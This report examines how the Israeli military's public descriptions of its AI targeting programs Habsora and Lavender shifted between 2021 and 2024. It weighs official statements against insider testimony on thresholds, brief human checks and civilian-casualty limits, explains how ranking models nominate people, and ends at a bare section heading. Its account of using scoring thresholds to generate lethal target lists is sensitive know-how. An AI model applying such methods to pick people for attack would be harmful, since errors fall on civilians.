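# How the Israeli military's public account of AI targeting changed, 2021–2024

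## How a strike target is chosen and where software enters

In 2021 a senior intelligence officer in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called artificial intelligence "a key component and power multiplier" in that May's eleven-day war with Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement that ruled Gaza (quoted in Ismailovic, 2025, *Algorithmic targeting*). In 2024, after press reports about a program called Lavender, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants. It wrote that its programs were "merely tools" that help analysts compare intelligence sources (IDF, 2024). Whether both accounts can be true depends on what the software contributed to choosing a target and what people still had to do.

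### The Targets Directorate and its target bank

An air force can strike only the targets its intelligence staff have found. In earlier Gaza campaigns, the Israeli Air Force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, according to Noah Sylvia's *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023), a study of Israeli defence AI, reports that before 2021 the IDF needed almost a year to produce 200 high-quality targets.

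The IDF responded by creating the Targets Directorate, on the orders of Aviv Kohavi when he became chief of the general staff. The directorate opened its centre in March 2019. According to IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019), it was to be the focal point for every unit that acquires targets, in emergencies and in routine times. Its hundreds of soldiers and analysts fill what officers call the target bank, which Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* defines as the list of potential strike targets in the event of a conflict. Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, built the AI programs that support this work, according to Dolinko and Antebi.

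Ynet's *Seek and destroy* reported that the directorate had several thousand Gaza targets on file when Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war began. The supply of targets again ran low during the campaign. An investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald found that the IDF then turned to a program called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", which could quickly generate hundreds more.

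### From raw intelligence to an attack

The IDF's statement of June 2024, last revised in October 2026, is the fullest official description of the process. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point, adds detail from general targeting practice in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), but says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses its programs. Both sources describe how the process should work. Insiders had already told journalists, in reports published in April 2024, that analysts checked far less than these descriptions suggest.

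The IDF first collects intelligence from satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, sensors, captured documents and open sources, and analysts assess and categorise it. An analyst who has read the reports, or a program that has searched them faster, can then make a suggestion, meaning a candidate for closer study, such as a house where fighters may be storing rockets or a man who may belong to an armed group.

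Identification is the analyst's judgement that the candidate is a lawful target. Israeli officers call it "incrimination". *The IDF's Meticulous Targeting of Hamas in Gaza* (The Algemeiner, 2023) explains the term as verifying that a target is military. The legal rule at this step is distinction, under which an attacker may aim only at military objectives, members of armed forces or organised armed groups, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage.

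Whether Israel considers a person a lawful target depends largely on membership in an armed group. John Merriam, a US Army lawyer who studied IDF targeting at the IDF's invitation, writes in Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023) that Israel regards every member of Hamas's military wing as open to attack based on membership alone. It rejects the narrower view, associated with the Red Cross, that this applies only to members with a continuous combat function. The IDF also accepts that it must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The certainty required is whatever is reasonable given the information available at the time. If membership is decisive, a program that estimates it is estimating whether a person can be targeted, and the standard sets no numerical threshold for that estimate.

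An authorised intelligence officer must then confirm the analyst's identification. An operational commander, not the intelligence officers who identified the target, approves the strike. Schmitt writes that the file goes to a "mission planning cell" of operators, planners, analysts and legal advisers, who consider whether and how to attack, so approval and strike planning overlap in practice. According to Merriam, military lawyers review each target that planners propose.

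The rule on precautions also requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to limit harm to civilians, for instance by choosing a smaller munition or giving a warning. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. Both duties continue during the attack, so the attacker must call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

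The military also uses software to plan strikes. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone signals to track how many of each block's residents had left. Officers told journalists that its readings informed what they could do in a given place and which weapons they could use. Human Rights Watch objects that cell towers locate a phone only roughly, and that they became less precise after Israel cut Gaza's power lines. If such a system undercounts the people in a block, even a careful commander will base the proportionality judgement on a wrong figure. Accounts differ on whether Habsora estimates likely civilian casualties. Sylvia notes press reports that it does, whereas Schmitt writes that neither Habsora nor Lavender produces such estimates.

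### Habsora for objects, Lavender for people

Habsora deals with buildings and other physical objects. The IDF says it combines separate datasets and suggests that the analyst look into objects that are more likely to belong to an armed group. The analyst must then independently examine the basis for each suggestion.

It is unclear how complete a suggestion is when it reaches the analyst. Press reports described complete, actionable targets. Sylvia thought this unlikely, because the program would have to assess the reliability of many kinds of source and would be far ahead of anything else militaries had deployed at that level. He thought it more likely that the software identifies patterns and areas of interest, which people then develop into targets. Even software this limited would let the directorate produce more targets.

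Descriptions of Lavender, which deals with people, diverge more sharply. The IDF calls it a "general-purpose database" that connects data points about operatives of armed groups, and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Schmitt illustrates this use with an intercepted call about a coming rocket attack. To find out whether the caller is a targetable member of Hamas, an analyst queries Lavender and gets everything collected on him. Human Rights Watch says Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the threshold above which a person can be marked as a target. In that account the software picks out suspects from the population, whereas Schmitt's analyst looks up someone already under suspicion.

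Both descriptions were written without access to the program. Schmitt worked from media reports, published explanations and conversations with targeting experts. Human Rights Watch relied in part on a 2023 talk in which a Unit 8200 officer described a scoring tool, which it believes was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. One apparent contradiction between them is mostly a matter of wording. Schmitt writes that Lavender has no "predictive" function, meaning that it does not anticipate who might join an armed group, while in machine learning a prediction is an estimate of any unknown fact, including who is a member today. But the two accounts do conflict on whether Lavender puts forward names.

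The division between objects and people is also not strict. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, includes the family homes of suspected militants among Habsora's outputs, and a home becomes a candidate target because of who lives in it.

Both programs are usually classed as decision-support systems, which Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, define as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers. Such systems date back to the 1970s. Neither program is a weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons and severely criticizes the Israeli programs, agrees that they do not fit that definition. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study comparing how American cadets and the general public rely on automated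 advice, puts the two programs in the same class as Ukraine's Delta and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System.

This agreement is narrower than it may seem, because "decision support" covers both software that only sorts intelligence and software that nominates targets. Wood and colleagues treat these as separate uses with separate problems, and place Habsora and Lavender under target nomination. A denial that a program selects targets autonomously therefore does not rule out that it nominates them.

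### How a program ranks people

The Unit 8200 officer described a method called positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, learns from examples of both. An intelligence service has files on people it has confirmed as members of an armed group, but it is unlikely to have similar files on people it has confirmed as non-members. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field, defines the setting as one where the learner has some positive examples and many unlabelled ones, each of which could belong to either group. The survey compares this to medical records, in which a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have the disease.

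The procedure starts from the known members. Engineers compute features for them and for everyone else, that is, measurable facts that might separate the two. Human Rights Watch cites examples from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200: sharing a chat group with a known militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In one common version the engineers then train a model to tell known members from the rest, treating the rest as non-members for the time being. What the model estimates is the chance that a person with given features is on the known list, which is not yet the chance that the person is a member. Bekker and Davis give the link between the two:

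Pr(known member | features) = c × Pr(member | features)

Here c is the share of all members whom the service already knows. If it knows a quarter of them, c is 0.25, and an output of 0.2 corresponds to a 0.8 chance of membership. Because c multiplies every score equally, the ranking is the same even if nobody knows c. The last step is to choose a threshold and list everyone who scores above it.

The equation holds only if the known members are a random sample of all members. That is doubtful for any intelligence service, because the members it knows about are the ones its methods are good at finding. If those methods favour heavy phone users, heavy phone use will raise anyone's score. Bekker and Davis write that learning from a biased sample needs additional assumptions when nobody understands the bias. Human Rights Watch goes further and says that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated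 guesswork". The survey supports a narrower criticism, that the scores' reliability depends on an assumption no outsider can check for Gaza.

Even a good ranking produces some wrong names, and how many depends on the threshold. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 adults belong to an armed group and that the service already knows 500 of them. The model scores the other 99,500 people from 0 to 100, 1,500 of whom are members the service hasn't found.

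| Threshold (invented) | Names on the list | Members | Non-members | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| 60 | 1,500 | 1,050 | 450 | 30% |
| 40 | 3,000 | 1,350 | 1,650 | 55% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 makes the list five times as long and adds most of the members missed at 80, but it also multiplies the number of non-members listed by more than 27. Of the 1,500 names added between 60 and 40, only 300 are members. Even at the lowest threshold, the same model wrongly lists fewer than 2 per cent of the 98,000 non-members. But non-members outnumber members 49 to 1, so these errors make up more than half the list. An officer who needs more targets can get them by lowering the threshold, without any new intelligence.

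Even when a person makes every final decision, the number of wrong decisions still depends on the threshold. Suppose that analysts review every name, keep all the real members and remove two thirds of the non-members. With a threshold of 80, the reviewed list has 560 names, of which 20, or about 4 per cent, are non-members. With a threshold of 40, it has 1,900 names, of which 550, or 29 per cent, are non-members.

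The analysts received a list of men whom a model had predicted to be members because they resembled known members, but nobody had established that they were. The IDF states that its tools generate no new intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise access, and that a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot by itself justify identifying him as a target. A scoring program could satisfy both statements, since it only draws inferences from intercepts and photographs already on file. How much an analyst's review corrects the program's errors depends on whether the analyst has other evidence. An analyst who confirms a high score by finding the same chat group and change of phone that produced it has counted the same evidence twice.

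## What the Israeli military said in public, 2021 to November 2023

From May 2021 to November 2023, Israeli officers speaking to reporters and at conferences, and articles on the IDF's website, described how AI was speeding up the search for targets. Most of these statements were about AI suggesting targets. A few also mentioned identifying and approving targets, steps that only people carry out according to official descriptions from 2024 onwards.

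### The May 2021 briefing and the "first AI war"

Soon after the eleven-day war, which Israel calls Operation Guardian of the Walls, an unnamed senior officer in the Intelligence Corps described the military's new software to the Jerusalem Post. *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* (2021), by the paper's military reporter Anna Ahronheim, lists three programs that soldiers in Unit 8200 had pioneered. Alchemist was a defensive program, separate from targeting, that warned troops in the field of possible attacks through a tablet that commanders carried. Gospel, also known as Habsora, generated recommendations for the research division of Military Intelligence, which used them to produce "quality targets" and passed these to the air force. The article does not describe what the third program, Depth of Wisdom, did.

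In this account, Gospel made suggestions and people turned them into targets, which is close to what the IDF wrote in 2024. The officer emphasised quantity. A new centre was producing hundreds of targets as the fighting developed, which the officer said allowed the military to fight for as long as it needed with "more and more new targets". According to Ahronheim, the IDF had gathered thousands of targets in Gaza over the previous two years and hundreds more during the war, including launchers aimed at Tel Aviv and Jerusalem.

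Ahronheim wrote that the Israeli military "is calling" the operation the first artificial-intelligence war, but the officer's quoted words were narrower. The officer said that AI had for the first time been a key component in fighting the enemy and that this was "a first-of-its-kind campaign for the IDF". In the headline, this claim about the IDF's own history became one about the world's. Ahronheim again attributed the phrase to the IDF in *The AI game changer* in July 2021, and Defense News' *Israel pushes military digital transformation in the age of 'artificial intelligence war'* credited it to "Israeli officials". The IDF probably did use the phrase with reporters, since two outlets reported it, but neither named a speaker. In September 2025, a former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that the war then under way was the world's first AI war.

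### A commander's book and an article on data analysts

The longest public argument for a target-producing machine, *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), also appeared in 2021, in English and under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication excerpted in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024), reported that it had confirmed the author was the commander of Unit 8200. The commander at the time was Yossi Sariel. The Guardian reported that same month that Sariel was understood to have had the IDF's permission to publish, and that he wrote the book for senior commanders and security officials after a year at the US National Defense University. Even with that permission, the book is one officer's argument and so is weaker evidence of policy than an official statement.

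Sariel proposed a machine that would process huge amounts of data and generate thousands of potential targets in the heat of a war. He said it would remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and "decision-making to approve the targets". The officer who briefed the Jerusalem Post had praised speed in producing targets, but Sariel also saw human approval as a cause of delay.

Sariel did not propose leaving decisions to software. He argues, for example, that people and machines working together could have identified Robert Bowers, who murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, as a potential terrorist. In his view, no number of analysts could have built a profile of Bowers in advance, and machine learning alone could neither predict the threat he posed nor decide to investigate him. The authorities did not yet suspect Bowers, so the software's task in this example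 is to help find him. Siman-Tov (2022), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, likewise reported the Unit 8200 commander's view that machines do not understand context or ethics and will not replace human decisions.

Some of the book's vocabulary recurs in official statements. According to Sharma's summary, Sariel wanted to connect an "intelligence factory", which uses data to create targets, with a "fire factory", which strikes them with suitable weapons at the right time. He called the combined power of people and machines "super cognition", and Ahronheim's May 2021 article used the same term to describe how the IDF had gathered targets so quickly. An Israeli press article quoted by Grunberg, in *Synergy*, noted that Sariel, like chief of staff Aviv Kochavi, described a "targets machine" that could win a war.

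On 29 December 2021, the IDF published *How do military data analysts assist in thwarting terror activity?*, an article for general readers about a new corps of analysts in its Intelligence Directorate. According to the article, the analysts' systems automatically filter the military's data and pick out "key data", the pieces that reveal a terrorist's pattern of behaviour. The IDF wrote that it could use these to "predict future terror activity", and gave the example of an Israeli strike in late 2019 on two men who were about to launch missiles. It credited the result to cooperation between people and machines and promised "rapid detection of terrorist targets and their accurate neutralization".

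This wording is only just compatible with a later denial that AI identifies militants. The IDF claimed to predict activity, and the pattern belonged to someone it already called a terrorist. The IDF did not explain how the analysts had established that he was one.

### Kochavi's first figures

In late 2022, while still chief of staff, Kochavi told a conference of Military Intelligence's Gazit Institute that the Targets Directorate had connected existing sensors to advanced AI. He said the IDF now produced as many targets "in a month or two, depending on the arena" as it used to identify in a year. JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did in a year'* (2022) reports that he also claimed unusually low civilian casualties in recent Gaza conflicts, with two civilians killed for every combatant, compared with seven in other wars fought by Western militaries.

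Kochavi returned to the subject in a January 2023 interview with the Jerusalem Post, just before he retired. The air force had attacked 200 targets belonging to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in 55 hours of fighting in August 2022. All Israel News' *Outgoing IDF chief says the IDF is ready to strike Iran* quotes him as saying this was "largely thanks to the new target administration that works with AI". The figure is a count of strikes, and the directorate could have found many of those targets months earlier.

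### Colonel Yoav's talk, February 2023

The most specific claim about people came from the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, identified only as Colonel Yoav, in a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University's AI Week. He was speaking to AI and cyber specialists, and several outlets covered the talk at the time.

In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, Yoav described one of the most significant tools his centre had built, a system that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people the IDF had previously incriminated. He said it took seconds to do what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, he said his team started from "original subgroups", calculated each one's close circle of contacts, computed relevant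 features, and had to "rank results and determine thresholds". Intelligence officers' feedback improved the algorithm. These are the main steps of the ranking method described earlier, including the choice of a cut-off.

Yoav said the IDF had used these capabilities in May 2021 to help target at least one commander of a Hamas missile squad and one from an anti-tank missile unit. Ynetnews, Ynet's English edition, has a blunter version, in which the system was used to identify leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants and eliminate them". If everyone in the pool was a known militant, the software only picked out the leaders among people whom the IDF already considered lawful targets. If the list of incriminated people was instead a starting point, the software was proposing new members. The steps described in the Jerusalem Post fit the second reading better, because a search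 of each subgroup's contacts leads to people outside it.

Yoav also said the new methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" in about ten days, which had at times taken almost a year. He called the change "breaking the human barrier", which recalls Sariel's bottleneck. He acknowledged reliability problems, saying that in wartime "our platforms go crazy with a lot of edge cases", meaning unusual inputs that the systems were not built for. His team had updated the platforms 150 times in ten days, he said.

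The military did not claim in these statements that software chose whom to kill. In the video of his talk, which the IDF had to answer questions about in 2024, Yoav insists that people make the decisions. His system made suggestions about individuals, and intelligence officers still made the identifications. But by his own account, the system was already suggesting that a particular person was dangerous.

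### Kochavi's hundred targets a day

Kochavi gave his best-known figures after leaving office, in an interview that Ynet published on 30 June 2023. "In the past, we would produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year," he said in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said that in May 2021 "this machine" generated 100 new targets a day, and that the IDF attacked half of them.

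By "machine", Kochavi meant the Targets Directorate, which he had just described as hundreds of officers and soldiers "powered by AI capabilities". Journalists later attributed his target figure to the software alone. Business Insider (2023) wrote that the AI system could generate as many as 100 targets a day once the IDF had activated it. Van der Hoeven's *AI picks targets in Gaza war* put the quotation beside a mention of a "target factory", which it identified as Habsora. Kochavi's wording made this reading easy, since he called the directorate a machine that processed data "faster and more effectively than any human".

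Kochavi recalled that a senior general had told him four years earlier that artificial intelligence "doesn't win wars". After May 2021, Kochavi went back to ask the general what he had been saying. Later in the interview, he warned that AI could displace people from decision-making altogether, including decisions about themselves, without their noticing. He was speaking of society at large and did not apply the warning to targeting.

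### Two accounts on 2 November 2023

On 2 November 2023, four weeks into the war, the IDF published an article on its website about a "target factory" that worked around the clock. It described the Targets Directorate and named Gospel, which used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF had already acknowledged the system in 2021, when an officer described Gospel to the Jerusalem Post, although Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* (2023) called the IDF article perhaps the first official acknowledgement of an AI-based targeting system.

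According to the IDF, the program extracted up-to-date intelligence and produced a recommendation for a researcher, "with the goal being" a complete match between the recommendation and a person's own identification. Van der Hoeven took this to mean that the two must match before a target goes forward, which would be a safeguard. The IDF's sentence could also mean that the software should come to agree with the analysts as often as possible, in which case it does not specify what happens when they disagree.

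In the same article, an unnamed spokesperson promised "great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to those not involved", according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. The directorate could send targets to the air force and the navy, and to ground commanders through an app called Pillar of Fire. The article described how a suggested target led to a strike, but it gave little detail on who approved each attack.

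That same day a senior intelligence official told reporters that the IDF had struck more than 11,000 targets since 7 October. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) combined his briefing with material from the newspaper's visit to the directorate's headquarters that spring. The official said that 90 per cent of the targets hit through the joint work of the AI and hundreds of intelligence staff were now "generated and struck in real-time". He also said that the AI-led target bank had helped troops destroy 150 tunnel targets on the first day of the ground invasion.

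The paper also said the extra capacity let the directorate look for low-level Hamas men without giving up its search for senior commanders. Before 2019, the directorate's predecessors could search deeply only for top-tier targets. They would not have followed up a vague report that a low-level Hamas man was near a partly concealed "green and orange wall", because the chance of finding him was too small.

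This change affects the legal judgement as well as the pace. Killing a junior member usually offers less military advantage than killing a commander, so the rule of proportionality allows less expected civilian harm in a strike on a junior member. The article presented the change only as a gain in efficiency.

### Why the production figures do not fit together

The table converts the claims into comparable rates. The last column is simple arithmetic on the speakers' own numbers.

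| Speaker or outlet | Earlier output | Later output | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, late 2022 | One year's targets | The same number in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |
| Colonel Yoav, February 2023 | 200 in almost a year | 200 in ten days, May 2021 | About 35 times |
| Kochavi, June 2023 | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day, May 2021 | 730 times |
| The Jerusalem Post, November 2023 | 10 in ten days | About 100 in ten days | 10 times |
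| Ynet, November 2023 | Not given | About 150 a day | Not given |

These figures cannot all be right if they count the same thing. Kochavi and Yoav were both describing May 2021, but Kochavi's 100 targets a day would make 1,100 over eleven days, more than five times Yoav's 200. The starting points also differ. Ten targets in ten days is a rate of about 365 a year, about seven times Kochavi's 50.

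Yoav, who ran an AI centre in Unit 8200, may have counted the targets that its tools had helped to produce, while Kochavi counted the output of the whole directorate. If so, AI tools contributed fewer than a fifth of the new targets in May 2021. This is compatible with Brumfiel's figures, in which about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel said it struck in that war came from Gospel. If half of Kochavi's 1,100 new targets were among those 1,500, the other 950 or so could have come from the thousands already in the bank.

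A similar mismatch could explain Kochavi's low starting point. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. Kochavi's 50 a year is close to the output of one such group. No official has confirmed that the figure came from a single group, but if it did, Kochavi compared that group with a directorate of hundreds, and much of the 730-fold increase came from added staff.

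Peacetime and wartime rates also differ. The Jerusalem Post's figure of 100 targets in ten days described the directorate's routine work, and counted targets that it had both found and approved. In war, fighters reveal their positions by firing, and a rocket crew that a sensor has just spotted may count as a new target. In one case Ynet described, intelligence staff found an anti-tank squad and a jet struck it within six minutes. A squad like that and a command centre that analysts have studied for months each count as one target.

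The figures from the start of the 2023 war also conflict with each other. At 150 a day, the directorate would have produced about 4,000 targets by 2 November. If 90 per cent of the 11,000 targets struck by then had been new, the IDF would have needed almost 10,000 new targets, or about 380 a day. The official may have meant only the most recent strikes, or only those that the directorate supported. Other commands may also have found targets. News outlets also differed on what a total of 12,000 counted. Ynet gave it as the number of targets identified in its headline but as the number struck in its text, while Business Insider interpreted the IDF's statement as 12,000 struck and "thousands" more identified.

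These numbers support the claim that the IDF was producing targets much faster than before, but they cannot show how much of the increase came from AI, and some analysts later thought the early claims oversold AI's role. The speakers also didn't say how many of the software's suggestions the IDF's own analysts had rejected, which would have given outsiders some idea of how closely people were checking it. The IDF may not have known that number for 2021. A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, found that the IDF had not kept data on the candidates its analysts discarded. Brumfiel reports that Gospel had therefore learned from many examples of targets but no examples of rejected candidates.

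## Insider reports and the military's answers, November 2023 onwards

Four weeks after the IDF published its "target factory" article, current and former intelligence officers described the same work to journalists. They agreed with the IDF that software had made targets plentiful, but said that people checked the results hastily and that commanders accepted far more civilian deaths than in earlier wars.

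### Habsora, November 2023

On 30 November 2023, +972 Magazine published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation with its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call. It draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The title comes from a former officer, who said that Habsora put quantity above quality and that someone looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it. A source who had worked in the Targets Directorate said that staff prepared targets automatically, from a checklist, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced.

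Five sources said the file on a private home stated how many civilians an attack might kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file listed five or fewer. One source said the number of deaths allowed in an attack on a senior figure had risen from dozens in earlier operations to hundreds. Raising such a limit makes more targets available, just as lowering a scoring program's threshold does.

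The IDF replied that it attacks military targets and not civilians, and that Hamas uses Gaza's residents as human shields.

### Lavender and Where's Daddy?, April 2024

The second investigation, +972's Lavender report of 3 April 2024, was about the targeting of people. It relies on testimony from six intelligence officers who had served in the current war and used AI to generate targets. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, covered the same testimony for the Guardian. +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's article does not independently confirm them.

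The officers said that in earlier wars "human target" meant a senior commander, whom the IDF would bomb at home only after a long incrimination process. After 7 October the IDF applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who they were. Lavender supplied names by rating almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100.

Four of the six officers said that the program had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. A senior officer whom the report calls B. said that this was a peak and that the total changed with the threshold. When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. The figure is the number of people on the list, not the number the IDF attacked.

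About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. According to the sources, the military then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. For a junior suspect, they only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said this check took him 20 seconds. Officers still had to consider the expected civilian harm, so the whole decision took longer.

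Other programs tracked the listed men to detect when they came home. One of them, Where's Daddy?, alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. A source said he had once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

Two sources said that in the first weeks the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. The military had accepted more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions when the target was a battalion or brigade commander.

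The 10 per cent error rate is hard to apply to the whole list. A tenth of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but B. said officers used a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and a lower threshold adds wrong names faster than right ones. It is also unclear what the staff tested, because +972 describes the result in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. Naming a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could count as correct on the first test and wrong on the second, and only the second matters under the IDF's membership rule. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of known operatives used in training included civil defence workers. If so, the program would have learned to flag similar people.

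### What the testimony can establish

Six officers who used a program can establish that it existed, what it showed them and what they did with it. Some of what they said was against their own interest, such as B.'s statement that he had "zero added value" beyond a stamp of approval. Some also defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another source argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, publicly called for a ceasefire in February 2024, according to an interview kept in the AI Incident Database. His views may have affected who came forward, but they do not explain why some sources defended the system.

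The officers could not know how common these practices were across the military, and they disagreed about when they happened. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. By the report's chronology, the military gave blanket approval for Lavender's lists at about the end of that period, so if E. is right, much of the bombing of junior men took place before officers could skip the checks. Another source said that tracking expanded to everyone Lavender had marked only some weeks later, around the ground invasion. The sources gave only a rough figure, in the thousands, for the number of people killed because of Lavender's output. Outsiders cannot work out a more exact figure because the IDF has not given anyone access to its systems (Sylvia, 2025).

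The most detailed later evidence comes from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. It also cited a New York Times report from the same week and soldiers' testimonies collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group.

| Claim in the Lavender report | Who made it | Later evidence |
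|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people on likely membership | Several officers | Three people told the Post the same |
| It marked 37,000 people | Four officers | None in the Post |
| Officers checked only that the target was male | Several officers | One person told the Post this was so at certain times |
| The check took 20 seconds | One officer | The Post reported vetting times of three minutes to five hours |
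| About 10 per cent of names were wrong | Several officers, citing an internal check | None in the Post |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers | About 15 according to Breaking the Silence, 20 according to the New York Times |
| A tool alerted officers when a listed man came home | Several officers | Human Rights Watch confirmed a tool with this function |

The Post's sources were also mostly anonymous, and some may have been the same people. Before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender. Two people said the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Checking therefore seems to have varied between units and over time, which helps to explain the different times reported. B.'s 20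 seconds was probably near the low end.

Staffing limited how thorough the checks could be. The Post put the target centre's staff at about 300 soldiers early in the war. Vetting 37,000 names at three minutes each would have taken each soldier about six hours. At five hours a name, it would have taken each soldier more than 600 hours, or over seven weeks of twelve-hour days, with no time left to check Habsora's suggestions.

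### The first official answer, February 2024

The IDF had answered detailed questions about Habsora before the Lavender report appeared. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) filed a freedom-of-information request on 10 December 2023. Its *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System* summarises the IDF's reply of 18 February 2024. The IDF said that the program shows the researcher the information behind each recommendation, and that the researcher examines the intelligence independently and recommends whether to approve the target. It said that at least one other party then reviews that decision. On 29 February the military's legal branch said that the use of Habsora was "fully consistent" with Israeli and international law.

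This reply fits what the IDF had said since 2021, that people decide whether to accept the software's recommendations. It does not rule out the hasty checks that +972's sources described, because the IDF did not say how long an examination takes or how often a researcher rejects a recommendation.

### The statement of 3 April 2024

The IDF answered +972 and the Guardian separately. It told +972 that it did not use AI to incriminate targets and that its programs were "auxiliary tools" for the officers who incriminated them. Its longer reply to the Guardian, which the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with a sentence that is missing from the copy on the IDF's own website. In that sentence, the IDF called some of the newspaper's claims "baseless in fact" and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of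 its directives and the law. It did not specify which claims it meant in each case.

After two paragraphs about Hamas and the IDF's commitment to the law, the IDF wrote in its statement that analysts use "information management tools" among other methods. It denied that any of its AI systems "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and called its information systems "merely tools" for analysts. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers had described practice rather than this rule, so both accounts can be accurate if commanders waived the rule for junior suspects, as +972's sources said they did.

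The IDF wrote that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on the military operatives of terrorist organisations. It did not say who or what had classified the people in the database as operatives. It added that the database was not a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". But the reporters had described a list of suspects, and the IDF could truthfully deny having a list of confirmed operatives while having a list of probable ones. The dispute is over whether officers treated probable operatives as if they were confirmed.

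The IDF then stated that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its legal policy on this had not changed during the war. The officers had described a change in practice rather than in law. They said that the military had started to hunt junior members at home, which the same legal rule would have allowed before.

The two accounts conflict on civilian deaths. The IDF wrote that it weighs military advantage against expected harm for each target, not "categorically". The officers said that a fixed limit on civilian deaths applied to all junior suspects, with no weighing of individual cases. Such a limit could coexist with individual assessments if it only marked the point at which an officer needed a superior's permission. One officer said that strikes within the limit needed no special permission, but he also said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did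 not exist".

The IDF's answer on bombs is easier to reconcile with the testimony. Three officers had said that the military used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save expensive ones. The IDF answered that unguided bombs are standard equipment and that the clear majority of its munitions were guided. A US intelligence estimate, which CNN reported in December 2023, put the unguided share at about 45 per cent. The military could have used mostly guided munitions overall and still used only unguided bombs against junior suspects.

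The IDF's statement ended by rejecting the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". The statement did not name Where's Daddy? or mention attacks on people at home anywhere else. The IDF did not say whether it had software that reported when a man entered his house, who could add names to it, or whether anyone confirmed that the man was still inside before the bomb fell. +972 reported that on several occasions the target was no longer inside. Five months later Human Rights Watch established that the IDF was using a tool that reported when a man entered his house, but could not confirm any other technical detail.

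### Whether the denial contradicts Colonel Yoav

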